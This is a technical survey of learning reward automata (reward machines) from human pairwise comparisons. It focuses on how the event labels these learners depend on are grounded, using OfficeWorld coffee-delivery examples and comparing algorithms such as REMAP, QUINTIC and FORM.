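# Grounding the events that reward automata learned from human preferences depend on

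## Reward automata, event detectors and human comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Someone has to define these numerical rewards. In the standard Markovian set-up, the reward for a step depends only on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached. A lot of what people want does not have this form. For example, arriving at an office is useful only if the agent has brought coffee, but the last step may look the same with or without it. A reward automaton, which most of the literature calls a reward machine, is a finite-state machine that can represent such tasks. It takes in high-level events such as "coffee collected", keeps track of as much of the past as the task requires, and outputs rewards.

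When nobody can write the automaton down, a learner can try to infer it from a person's judgements. Here, those judgements are comparisons, in which a person looks at two trajectories (records of the states and actions of a whole run) and decides which is better, or that they are equally good. An event detector turns the raw states or camera images in a trajectory into the events that the automaton takes as input. Grounding is the problem of tying each event to the observations in which it occurs.

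### The automaton and its labels

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines with a simple motivation. Somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see its structure and learn faster from it. Definitions have varied a little since. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, define a reward machine as a tuple

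⟨U, P, δᵘ, δʳ, u₀, u_A, u_R⟩

U is a finite set of nodes. (Papers usually call them "states", which are easy to confuse with the environment's states.) P is a finite set of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The function δᵘ : U × 2ᴾ → U takes the current node and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next node. Here 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P. The function δʳ : U × U → ℝ gives the reward for moving from one node to another. The automaton starts in u₀, reaches u_A when the agent completes the task, and reaches u_R when the agent has failed beyond recovery.

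Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general reward machine that outputs a whole reward function at each node, and call the version that outputs plain numbers a "simple reward machine". Only simple reward machines matter below. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward machine as a Mealy machine, an automaton with outputs on its transitions. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn a Moore machine, which has outputs on its nodes, and note that one can convert either kind into the other.

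The event detector, or labelling function, is a map L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, where S is the set of environment states and A the set of actions. It takes one transition and returns the set of propositions that hold there, called the label of the step. The sequence of labels along a trajectory is its label trace. In the original 2018 definition, L depended only on the state reached. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the execution trace, which the agent perceives, from the observation trace, which consists of labels. Its algorithm for learning the automaton receives only the labels.

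A reward automaton cannot use information that the labels leave out. Parac and colleagues require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and whether the episode has ended. Suppose a building has two coffee machines and one proposition, "coffee", covers both. If the person cares which machine the coffee came from, no automaton over that proposition can express that preference, however many nodes it has.

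A second limit comes from the automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) show that reward machines can distinguish histories only as far as a finite set of regular expressions over the propositions can. This covers sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting, such as a reward that depends on exactly how many times a proposition has been true. Counting up to three is possible with a few extra nodes.

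### Fetching coffee in OfficeWorld

The running example is the standard one of this literature. OfficeWorld is a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which the agent observes its position and moves up, down, left or right. Some cells are special: coffee machines, a mail point, an office, four places marked A to D, and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. Each kind of special cell has a proposition, which is true when the agent stands there. In the coffee task the agent must go to a coffee machine and then to the office, for a reward of 1. The automaton has four nodes:

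- *Start* (u₀). The agent has no coffee. A label with "coffee" in it, and neither "office" nor "decoration", leads to the next node.
- *Has coffee* (u₁). The automaton waits here for "office".
- *Done* (u_A). Entering this node from *has coffee* pays 1, and the episode ends.
- *Failed* (u_R). Breaking a decoration leads here.

Any label that matches no outgoing arrow leaves the automaton where it is.

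Parac and colleagues work through a good trajectory. The agent starts at cell (4,6), moves left to the coffee machine at (3,6), goes back right to (4,6), then down to (4,5) and down again to the office at (4,4). The label trace is

⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩

and the automaton passes through *start*, *start*, *has coffee*, *has coffee*, *has coffee*, *done*. There is one more node than there are labels because the automaton is already in *start* before the first label arrives. The reward is 1.

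Now a bad trajectory with the same errands in the wrong order. From (4,6) the agent goes down, down to the office, up, up, left to the coffee machine and right again to (4,6). Its label trace is

⟨{}, {}, {office}, {}, {}, {coffee}, {}⟩

The office label arrives while the automaton is still in *start*, where the label has no effect. The coffee label then moves the automaton to *has coffee*, where the trajectory ends with a reward of 0.

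Both trajectories contain the move down from (4,5) into the office at (4,4), which earns 1 in the good trajectory and nothing in the bad one. No function of position can assign this move both rewards, and adding the action and the previous position as inputs does not help, because those are also the same in both trajectories.

In general, a reward on positions cannot even rank the two trajectories correctly. Suppose the good agent collects the coffee, returns to (4,6), and then goes down, up, down, down to reach the office. It now makes six moves, like the bad agent, and both agents visit (4,6) three times, (4,5) twice, and the coffee machine and the office once each. Any reward that is a sum over cells therefore gives the two trajectories the same total, although a person who wants coffee delivered does not rate them the same.

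Adding the automaton's node to the state makes the reward Markovian over pairs of position and node, although it is not Markovian over positions alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms work again once the agent keeps track of both.

### Compressing label traces

Most steps in a trajectory are uneventful, and algorithms that learn automata slow down as traces get longer, so researchers compress the traces. Parac and colleagues drop all empty labels and then merge identical adjacent labels. The good trajectory becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the bad one ⟨{office}, {coffee}⟩, which makes the difference in order clear.

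*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) merge adjacent repeats without dropping empty labels. Dropping them can change the task. If the agent visits the coffee machine, walks away and comes back for a second cup, the trace is ⟨{coffee}, {}, {coffee}⟩. Merging repeats leaves this trace unchanged. Dropping the empty label first puts the two coffees side by side, and merging then turns them into one, so a person who wanted two cups could not convey that.

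Merging has its own drawback because it discards duration. Xu and colleagues use a driving task in which a car on an ordinary road must stop at each intersection for exactly one time unit. Stopping twice in a row breaks the rule, but after merging it looks the same as stopping once.

Toro Icarte and colleagues found that compression considerably improved the automata they could find within a fixed computing budget, provided that repeats carry no information. However, the learner is trained only on compressed traces, while the agent later runs the automaton on uncompressed ones, where the same label may occur many times in a row and move the automaton through unintended nodes. They therefore constrain the learner so that any label σ that leads into node u also keeps the automaton in u; that is, δᵘ(u′, σ) = u implies δᵘ(u, σ) = u. The coffee automaton satisfies this constraint, since standing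 at the coffee machine for ten steps has the same effect as standing there for one. If one also drops empty labels, an empty label must never move the automaton to a different node.

### What a comparison is evidence of

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) support using comparisons instead of scores by citing experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave less variable answers, partly because they did not have to remember a fixed scale. However, a comparison carries less information than a score, and people are not perfectly consistent, so a learner needs a model of how people choose their answers.

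The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each trajectory a score G. The probability that the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

where β > 0 is a temperature that sets how erratic the person is. With a score of 1 for the good coffee trajectory and 0 for the bad one, β = 1 gives a probability of 0.73 that the person picks the good one, and β = 0.2 gives 0.993. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and doubling all scores together with β changes nothing either. A learner fits the model by choosing the rewards that make the observed answers most probable, which in practice means minimising the sum of −log P over all the comparisons. The basic formula has no separate answer for "equally good".

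The formula leaves open what G is, and there are two candidates in the literature.

Bewley and colleagues assume that people compare trajectories by their *sum of rewards*, a common assumption in preference-based reward learning. Hsiung and colleagues instead use the value of the *final node*, which is the output of the node where the automaton stops at the end of a sequence. Their teacher prefers the sequence with the higher value, rates sequences with equal values equally, and never makes errors. The final-node rule can also model a noisy person who judges by outcomes if the node's value is used as G in the Bradley-Terry formula.

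Without discounting, the two models agree on the coffee task. The only reward comes on entering *done*, which ends the episode, so the sum is 1 exactly when the final node is *done*. Xu and colleagues, however, multiply a reward by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the direct delivery scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the dithering one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, but the final-node model still ranks them equally. The discounted sum fits a person who prefers prompt coffee, and the final node fits a person who only checks whether the coffee arrived.

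Loops make the gap much wider. In one experiment in the 2020 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated cheetah-like robot runs back and forth between two points and earns 1,000 for each lap, less a small penalty for using force. One learning method reached about nine laps per episode and another about six. Nine laps earn a much higher summed reward, but the automaton returns to the same node after each lap, so a comparison by final node rates the two results as equally good.

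Final-node preferences are a special case of undiscounted summed-reward preferences on the same automaton. Suppose the person judges a trajectory by its final node, with a value f(u) for each node u, and each transition from u to u′ gives reward f(u′) − f(u). The intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory, so the rewards sum to f(final node) − f(u₀), where u₀ is the initial node. Since f(u₀) is the same for every trajectory, it drops out of every comparison. The reverse does not hold, because expressing the lap count by final node would require a separate node for every number of laps.

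The same answer supports different conclusions depending on how the person judges. If the person judges by final node and makes no errors, "A is better than B" proves that the two label traces end in different nodes. If the person judges by summed rewards, the traces may end in the same node and differ only in the rewards collected along the way. If a learner assumes final-node judgements but the person counts laps, it will keep adding nodes to explain the answers, and none of those nodes will correspond to anything the person has in mind.

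### Why the labels need grounding

All of this work assumed that the event labels were given, and most of the benchmarks provide them. In OfficeWorld, the detector takes the agent's coordinates from the simulator and checks whether a coffee machine is at that cell, which takes almost no computation and is never wrong.

A robot with a camera has no such table, so it must determine from pixels whether the object ahead is a coffee machine and whether it is near enough to count as being "at" it. The event is also less clear. In the grid, standing on the right cell is by definition collecting coffee, but a robot in a real office can stand at the machine for a minute and leave without a cup. A detector based on location will still record that coffee was collected, even though the person comparing videos will notice the missing cup.

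A bad detector can cause errors that no choice of automaton can correct. If the detector never recognises the coffee machine, the label trace of the good trajectory becomes ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. An agent that ignores the coffee and moves back and forth in the corridor (down, up, down, down) produces the same trace even with a correct detector. An automaton is a deterministic function of its labels, so it must end in the same node and give the same total reward for both trajectories. The Bradley-Terry probability is therefore 0.5 whatever rewards one chooses, although the person prefers the delivered coffee every time. More comparisons of the same pair will not help. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) makes the same point for observed rewards instead of comparisons, also with a coffee and office example: under a wrong labelling function, there may be no reward machine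 that reproduces the rewards the agent received.

Most work on learning reward machines assumes a perfect detector, as Parac and colleagues note, but sensors and recognition models sometimes miss events or report false ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021) require that the learner receive a finite set of detectors in advance, and REMAP, the comparison-based algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues, starts from an alphabet of events that learner and teacher both know. Writing the detectors by hand is a lot of work for the user. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call specifying a reward machine together with its labelling function "a daunting task", and their own demonstrations are still grid worlds.

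## What existing learners assume about event labels

Several algorithms already infer automata from comparisons. REMAP (Reward Machine Acquisition from Preferences), by Hsiung and colleagues, comes closest to learning a reward automaton from a person's judgements. All of these algorithms take sequences of event labels as input, so running one on a robot's camera images first requires detectors that produce the labels. Most also need the judge to give more information than "this one is better".

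### How L* builds an automaton from questions

REMAP modifies L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite automaton that sorts sequences into two classes, accepted and rejected. It involves a learner and a teacher who knows the correct automaton. Both know the alphabet, the finite set of letters that can occur in a sequence. For a reward automaton, each letter is a label.

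The learner can ask the teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks for the class of one sequence. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete candidate automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or refutes it with a counterexample, a sequence that the candidate misclassifies.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a prefix (the beginning of a sequence), each column represents a suffix (a way of continuing it), and each cell holds the class of the sequence they form. L* cannot observe the automaton's nodes directly, but two prefixes that lead to the same node must give the same result under every suffix. It therefore treats prefixes with identical rows as one node until it finds a suffix that gives them different results.

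The learner can build a candidate only when the table is closed and consistent. The table is *closed* if adding any one letter to any listed prefix produces a row that some listed prefix already has, so every arrow has a node to point to. It is *consistent* if prefixes with identical rows still have identical rows after the same letter is added to each, so no node has two different arrows for one letter. The learner adds a prefix if the table is not closed or a suffix if it is not consistent, then makes more membership queries to fill the new cells.

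### REMAP on the coffee task

Because people find comparing easier than scoring, REMAP replaces membership queries with preference queries, in which the teacher compares two sequences. The answers don't give values, so the cells of the table hold variables. An answer of "equally good" merges two variables into one, and a strict preference adds an inequality between them.

Once the merged table is closed and consistent, it determines the nodes and arrows of the automaton. A constraint solver then assigns the remaining variables values that satisfy all the inequalities, chosen from a finite set that the learner and teacher both know. The learner submits the resulting automaton as an equivalence query. If the teacher rejects it, the teacher returns a counterexample with its correct value.

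The coffee task without decorations is small enough to work through by hand. Here c stands for the label {coffee} and o for {office}, empty labels are omitted, and the possible values are 0 and 1. The teacher gives a sequence the value 1 if an o comes anywhere after a c, and 0 otherwise.

1. The learner starts with the empty sequence ε and its extensions c and o. The teacher rates all three equally good, so they share one variable, x. The candidate has a single node. The solver may give x either value; say it picks 0.
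2. The teacher rejects the candidate and returns the counterexample co with the value 1. The learner adds co and its prefix c to the listed prefixes and compares the new sequences with the old ones. Since co is better than ε, it gets a new variable y, with y > x and y = 1. That leaves x = 0.
3. The prefixes ε and c both have the row x, but adding o turns the first into o, which has the value x, and the second into co, which has the value y. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix o as a second column.

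The table is now as follows.

| Prefix | Nothing added | Followed by o | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | x | x | start |
| c | x | y | has coffee |
| co | y | y | done |
| o | x | x | start |
| cc | x | y | has coffee |
| coc | y | y | done |
| coo | y | y | done |

The top three rows are the nodes, and the other four give the remaining arrows. For instance, o has the same row as ε, so visiting the office first leaves the automaton in *start*. The teacher confirms this candidate, and the learner finishes after two equivalence queries and comparisons among 11 sequences.

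The nodes *start* and *has coffee* have the same value, so a person comparing an agent holding coffee with an agent holding nothing answers "equally good". The learner separates the two nodes only because it also compares what happens when each agent then goes to the office. This comparison works only if a coffee detector supplies the letter c.

### What the teacher has to supply

The alphabet in REMAP consists of all subsets of the propositions, so it doubles in size with each new proposition. OfficeWorld has eight kinds of special cell, which give 256 letters, although only nine can occur if no cell belongs to more than one kind. REMAP extends each listed prefix with every letter, and each extension requires comparisons.

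A preference query is also a sequence of letters that the learner has composed, and there may be no recording of it. A simulated teacher can evaluate any such sequence, but a human judge needs a trajectory to look at, so someone must first produce one with exactly that label trace. This may be impossible if, for example, the query places the agent at the coffee machine and in the office in the same step and the building has no location where both labels hold.

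The equivalence query is even harder for a person to answer, because it covers every possible sequence. It also returns the counterexample's value, which gives more information than a comparison. In the coffee example the value was redundant, because y > x leaves only one assignment when the possible values are 0 and 1. When they are 0, 1 and 2, y > x allows three assignments, and comparisons alone are not enough to identify the correct one.

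Hsiung and colleagues use the value returned with each counterexample in their proof that REMAP terminates. Each rejected candidate has either too few nodes or a wrong value somewhere, and learning the counterexample's true value rules out all the alternatives for that variable at once. A weaker teacher that reported only that the candidate's value was wrong would rule out one alternative at a time.

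Under the final-node model, any numbers in the right order rank finished trajectories correctly. When an agent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, the numbers' values also matter, because the agent compares averages.

A learner could approximate an equivalence query with comparisons alone by drawing pairs of recorded trajectories, having the person compare them, and checking each answer against the candidate's ranking. A disagreement would show that the candidate assigns the wrong value to at least one of the two sequences, but not which one, so the learner would have to add both to the table. The learner would also lose the returned values, so the published proof of termination would no longer apply.

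### OfficeWorld and Craft World

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four tasks from OfficeWorld and ten from Craft World, a grid world where the agent gathers materials and makes things from them. They ran the algorithm 100 times on each task, using the task's hand-written reward machine as the teacher.

When the teacher can check candidates exactly, the theory guarantees a correct automaton with the fewest possible nodes, and the experiments confirmed this. The other version of the teacher checks each candidate on a limited number of random sequences, five letters long on average, so it can accept a wrong one. The researchers counted a learned automaton as matching the true one only if the two agreed on every sequence in a test set, which held about 35,000 to 36,000 sequences for the eight smaller tasks and 1.4 million to 24.6 million for the six larger Craft World tasks. As the teacher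 tested more sequences per candidate, the share of matching automata rose to 1 on all 14 tasks.

They also trained agents on the learned machines and measured how much less reward per step these agents received than agents trained on the true machine. The difference fell to zero as the teacher's checks became more thorough.

The number of comparisons depends on N, the number of different sequences in the final table. Hsiung and colleagues at first compared every pair, which for 1,000 sequences means 499,500 comparisons. Their later version sorts the sequences and infers most of the order by transitivity. With the exact teacher, the number of comparisons closely follows 0.2114 N ln N, or about 1,460 for 1,000 sequences, where L* would use 1,000 membership queries. Sorting makes the method far more practical, but it would still be hard for a person to give 1,460 answers without a mistake, and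 an early mistake in a sort can misplace many sequences.

In the six larger Craft World tasks, the hand-written machines had one arrow for event a and another for event b, so a step in which both events occurred matched both arrows and gave the machine two possible next nodes. Hsiung and colleagues fixed this by adding a node for the simultaneous case, which made the machines bigger. A designer can often set up a grid world so that such steps never arise. With camera images, two detectors often fire on the same frame, so a designer who learns an automaton from images has to decide how to interpret such a frame.

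### Judges who add up, abstain or have other preferences

In REMAP, "equally good" always means that two sequences have the same value at their final node. That definition is wrong for a person who adds up rewards along the way. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) introduced QUINTIC, which covers sums, discounted sums and products as well as final-node values. The learner is given both alphabets, as in REMAP, and also the formula the teacher uses.

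When trajectories are compared by their summed rewards, the comparisons no longer determine which individual rewards are equal. Suppose that trajectory A's total rises from 1 to 3 on its last step, and B's from 0 to 1. A is ahead both before and after the last step, and both totals rise. If A's total had risen only to 2, these comparisons would have had the same results, but the two last steps would have earned equal rewards. QUINTIC therefore guesses which rewards are equal. It assumes as many equalities as the answers allow, which favours small automata, then builds a candidate and backtracks if a counterexample refutes the guess.

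With a simulated teacher, the algorithm learned all 25 target automata in the experiments. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP, and solving the constraints could take a long time, especially when the teacher reported only that a value was wrong. Using a more realistic judge therefore made the search harder, and the labels were still assumed to be correct.

Some judges may also decline to rank two outcomes. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) allows "incomparable" as an answer distinct from "equally good". In its example, a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome is pollinating tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst is pollinating no flowers, only daisies, or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or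 orchids both fall between these, and the supervisor does not rank them against each other. A single score per trajectory cannot represent this, because any two scores are either equal or ordered.

Rahmani and Fu's learner works from a fixed batch of comparisons and does not ask questions. It groups sequences that are ranked equal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, and orders the groups by the strict preferences. It then builds a tree with a branch for each sequence and merges nodes wherever this does not put sequences from different groups at the same node. Deciding whether any automaton with at most k nodes fits a given batch is NP-complete, so an efficient method for arbitrary batches is unlikely to exist. However, the merging algorithm runs in polynomial time, and Rahmani and Fu prove that it recovers the smallest correct automaton if the batch is rich enough. Roughly, the sequences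 must reach every node and use every arrow of that automaton, and the comparisons must distinguish every pair of nodes and determine how any two sequences in the batch relate.

The experiment used the letters t, d and o, one for each flower, and a computer generated the comparisons from the true automaton. For each batch size, the researchers drew ten random batches and counted how often the algorithm recovered the true automaton.

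| Sequences in the batch | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, each compared with a third of the batch | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Recovered, each compared with half of the batch | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Adding sequences does not help much if too few pairs are compared. In the first row, every batch of 300 or more sequences that failed to meet the conditions did so because the answers left the relation between at least one pair unsettled. The good results also require a lot of answers, since a batch of 200 sequences, each compared with half of the others, contains at least 10,000 comparisons. That is far more than one would ask of a supervisor for an automaton with three letters, and Rahmani and Fu name choosing the pairs actively, with human feedback, as their next step.

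Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, make the weakest assumption about what a comparison means, which is that the judge never prefers an unacceptable trajectory to an acceptable one. Their automaton only separates acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones. In their robot example, the letters are the colours of the tiles. The robot starts with the rules that it must avoid red lava tiles and reach a yellow recharging tile. It has to learn that after crossing blue water it must visit a brown drying tile before it recharges.

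If the user prefers B to A, the learner can discard every candidate that accepts A and rejects B, but it cannot conclude that A and B end in different nodes, since both may be acceptable and B merely quicker. This weaker inference suits human judges, who see the whole video and may well be influenced by speed or smoothness, which the automaton's alphabet does not include. If B were merely quicker, REMAP's rule would still force A and B into different nodes, adding a distinction that is not part of the task.

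However, comparisons alone can never identify the automaton, because one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both agree with any set of comparisons. The learner must therefore also ask some membership queries. Shah and colleagues let the user set a penalty for each kind of question, and an online rule picks the next question based on its penalty and how many candidate automata it is likely to eliminate. They found that extra comparisons could replace a substantial number of membership queries. This is useful if, as they argue from earlier studies, people make more mistakes when judging one trajectory in isolation.

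### Wrong answers and wrong labels

A wrong "equally good" answer is especially harmful to learners that merge on ties. If the teacher in the coffee example once rated o and co as equal, x and y would become one variable. Any strict preference between the two groups would then require x > x, and the solver would find no solution. Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a result only for consistent answers and leave inconsistency to future work. The grouping step in Rahmani and Fu's algorithm has the same weakness, because one false tie joins two whole groups. Only Shah and colleagues provide a remedy. Their algorithm can find and ignore a limited number of answers that contradict each other, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

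A detector error can produce the same kind of contradiction even when the judge makes no mistake. Suppose the detector misses the coffee in a good trajectory, and the judge prefers that trajectory to one that went straight to the office. Both trajectories are then labelled o, so the learner receives the answer that o is better than o. A method that resolves contradictions by dropping answers would discard this one, although it is the only evidence that the detector failed.

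Simulated judges hide this problem, and RLAF (Reinforcement Learning from Automaton Feedback) makes it easy to see why. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, start from a given labelling function and a given automaton, and use the automaton in place of a human to generate comparisons, from which a reward function is then learned. One of their scoring rules is

score = w_s · N_s − w_d · d

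where N_s is the number of subgoals that the agent completed in the right order, d is its distance from the next subgoal at the end, and the weight w_s is much larger than w_d. Alinejad and colleagues report that agents trained this way learn tasks with several ordered steps in grid worlds and continuous environments, and that they often outperform agents trained with reward machines.

In the coffee task with w_s = 10 and w_d = 1, the good trajectory completes both subgoals and scores 20. The trajectory that visits the office before the coffee machine completes one subgoal and ends two cells from the office, so it scores 8. If the detector misses the coffee in the good trajectory only, the automaton records no subgoal and coffee remains the next one. The agent ends three cells from the coffee machine, so the good trajectory scores −3. The bad trajectory then always ranks higher, although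 a person watching the two videos would still choose the one in which the coffee is delivered.

In the experiments of REMAP, QUINTIC, and Rahmani and Fu, each judgement by a teacher or comparison between trajectories depends only on the label sequence that the learner also receives, so no answer can disagree with the labels. These experiments are good evidence that a learner can recover an automaton from comparisons when the labels are right. They do not test grounding, which would require a judge who sees the trajectory itself.

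| Learner | Source of labels | Judge | Domain | Treatment of label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMAP (Hsiung and colleagues) | Finite alphabet that learner and teacher both know | Simulated; also returns the counterexample's value | OfficeWorld and Craft World | None; assumes correct labels |
| QUINTIC (Hsiung and colleagues) | Finite alphabet and value formula that both sides know | Simulated; also returns a value, or reports that a value is wrong | 25 target automata | None; assumes correct labels |
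| Rahmani and Fu | Given letters, one per kind of flower | Simulated, from the true automaton | Bee robot in a garden | None; assumes correct labels |
| Shah and colleagues | Given finite alphabet, such as tile colours | Oracles for membership and comparison | Robot on coloured tiles; monotone predicates | Assumes correct labels; ignores a limited number of contradictory answers |
| RLAF (Alinejad and colleagues) | Given labelling function | The given automaton | Grid worlds and continuous environments | None; label errors also distort the comparisons |

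## Choosing the events and obtaining their detectors

The learners described above all start from a fixed alphabet of events, so someone has to choose the events before the first comparison. The automaton cannot express some of the person's preferences if the alphabet is too small, and learning takes more comparisons and computation if it is too large. Each event also needs a detector, and published methods for obtaining one differ a lot in what they require from the designer.

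### When the labels keep enough

Write ℓ(A) for the label trace of trajectory A and G(A) for the person's score for A. The events and their detectors are sufficient for that person if, for every two trajectories A and B,

ℓ(A) = ℓ(B) implies G(A) = G(B).

An automaton over a given set of labels can represent a person's preferences only if the person is indifferent between any two trajectories with the same label trace. If this condition holds, the score depends only on the label trace, and the remaining limit is that a finite automaton cannot count without bound.

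The condition depends on the person, so the labels can leave out the colour of the carpet if that person doesn't care about it. Event names also don't have to be accurate. A "coffee" detector that only checks whether the agent is standing at the machine is good enough as long as the agent always leaves with a full cup.

In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) train a robot arm to stack and sort blocks, and require only that goal states and non-goal states get different labels. This weaker condition is enough when only the final arrangement of the blocks matters. If a person also cares about what happens along the way, the labels must meet the full condition.

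A wrong detector can break the condition even when the list of events is complete. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* has an example with two rows of five cells. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row and the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, but the faulty detector also reports an office in the cell directly above the real one. An agent picks up the coffee, walks along the top row to the false office and steps down into the real one. We can add a second agent that follows the same route but bumps into the wall at the false office and stays there. Both label traces end with two office labels in a row, although only the first agent has delivered the coffee.

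### Testing for a missing event

To test the condition, a designer can group the recorded trajectories by label trace, draw pairs from within a group, and ask people which trajectory in each pair is better. Every automaton over these labels implies a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.5 for such a pair. If people consistently prefer one trajectory, an event is missing or a detector is wrong.

Suppose two robots each collect a coffee and carry it to the office. The first arrives with a full cup, but the second spills half the coffee on the way. No proposition records spills, so after compression both traces are ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. Ten people watch videos of both deliveries, and nine prefer the one without the spill. If people were indifferent, nine or more of the ten would choose the same video only about 2% of the time.

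The fix is to add a proposition "spill", which is true when coffee leaves the cup. The second trace becomes ⟨{coffee}, {spill}, {office}⟩, and the automaton gets a new node, *half a cup*, between *has coffee* and *done*. With β = 1, the reward for the clean delivery must be about 2.2 higher than for the spilled one to match a person who prefers the clean delivery in nine answers out of ten, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the person judges by final node, the two deliveries must also end in different nodes.

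At ten answers per pair, testing 50 pairs this way takes 500 answers, and the designer should expect about one false alarm. The designer can instead collect two answers per pair and count how often they agree. If the judges are indifferent, the two answers will agree on about 25 of the 50 pairs by chance, and on 33 or more only 1.6% of the time. However, this test is weak when the problem is rare. If one pair in five differs by a spill, and people avoid the spill nine times out of ten, the expected number of agreements only rises to 28. It is therefore better to pick same-label pairs that look very different on video than to draw them at random.

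Several things can mislead the test:

- Judges may favour the video on the left, so the designer should randomise the sides.
- They may prefer the quicker or smoother trajectory. The designer then has to decide whether speed is part of the task or something to hold constant within each pair.
- Compression may be to blame. If people are indifferent when the uncompressed traces match but not when only the compressed ones do, the lost information is in the repeats or the empty labels.
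- A pass means little if the recordings lack variety. If no recorded robot ever spilled anything, no pair can reveal that people care about spills.

To find out which repair is needed, someone can watch both videos and label the existing propositions by hand. If the hand labels differ between the two trajectories, a detector is wrong. If they are the same, an event is missing, and the quickest way to identify it is probably to ask the judges why they chose the trajectory they did.

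The test follows from the definition of an automaton, and its judges must see the trajectories themselves, not just the labels. It also uses up answers that contribute little else, since comparing a same-label pair gives no information about which automaton over the current labels is right.

### The price of a large vocabulary

Each added event doubles the number of possible labels, which is a reason not to include every event that could matter. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) lists eight propositions for OfficeWorld, which allow 256 labels, and adding "spill" would make 512.

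In an observation table like REMAP's, every node needs an arrow for every letter, so an automaton with n nodes and an alphabet of k letters needs at least nk + 1 rows. The coffee example, with three nodes and two letters, had seven. Going from 256 letters to 512 raises the minimum for three nodes from 769 rows to 1,537. The formula that Hsiung and colleagues fitted to their experiments predicts that this would raise the number of comparisons from about 1,080 to about 2,380, not counting any additional nodes that the spill requires.

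Restricting the alphabet to labels that can occur greatly reduces the number of rows. OfficeWorld has nine such labels, so three nodes need 28 rows. A spill can happen in any cell, so adding it as an event doubles the labels to 18 and raises the number of rows to 55. The relative increase is about the same as with the full alphabet, but the total is now manageable.

Learners that search for rules about individual propositions grow more slowly. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, count the rules available to one such learner as

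(|U| − 2) · (|U| − 1) · k · 2|P|

where |U| is the number of nodes, |P| the number of propositions, and k now stands for the number of alternative arrows allowed between two nodes. The first factor leaves out the accepting and rejecting nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, and the last is there because a rule can require a proposition to be true or to be false. The four-node coffee automaton with k = 1 and eight propositions gives 96 rules. A ninth proposition raises this to 108, whereas a fifth node raises it to 192. The learner has to choose a subset of these rules, so each extra rule doubles the number of subsets, but by this count an extra event is much cheaper than an extra node. An event that saves a node can be well worth adding.

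### Quantifiers in place of nodes

A First-Order Reward Machine (FORM) uses fewer nodes by letting its arrows refer to whole classes of objects. In Ardon and colleagues' example, an agent moves through a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints, with two of each colour. It must visit all the yellow ones, then any blue one, and then the goal.

An ordinary automaton needs a node for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited. Two yellow checkpoints require four nodes (neither, the first, the second, or both), and six require 64. A first-order machine has one arrow with the condition "for all X, yellow(X)" and another with "there is an X with blue(X)", however many checkpoints there are.

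To evaluate "for all", the machine keeps a buffer of the labels seen since it entered the current node, and empties it when it moves to another node. The condition becomes true once every yellow checkpoint has appeared in the buffer. For "there is", one matching object in the latest label is enough. The agent gets an extra yes-or-no input for each yellow checkpoint to show which ones remain. Because the buffer records which checkpoints have been seen, the learner doesn't have to discover each combination as a separate node.

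Ardon and colleagues measured how long the final learning step took, with a limit of one hour:

| Task | Ordinary automaton | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | Timed out | 12.8 s |

In the second task both machines have the same number of nodes and the advantage almost disappears, which supports the idea that the saving comes from the difference in the number of nodes. Ardon and colleagues also took a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six, where it sped up training considerably.

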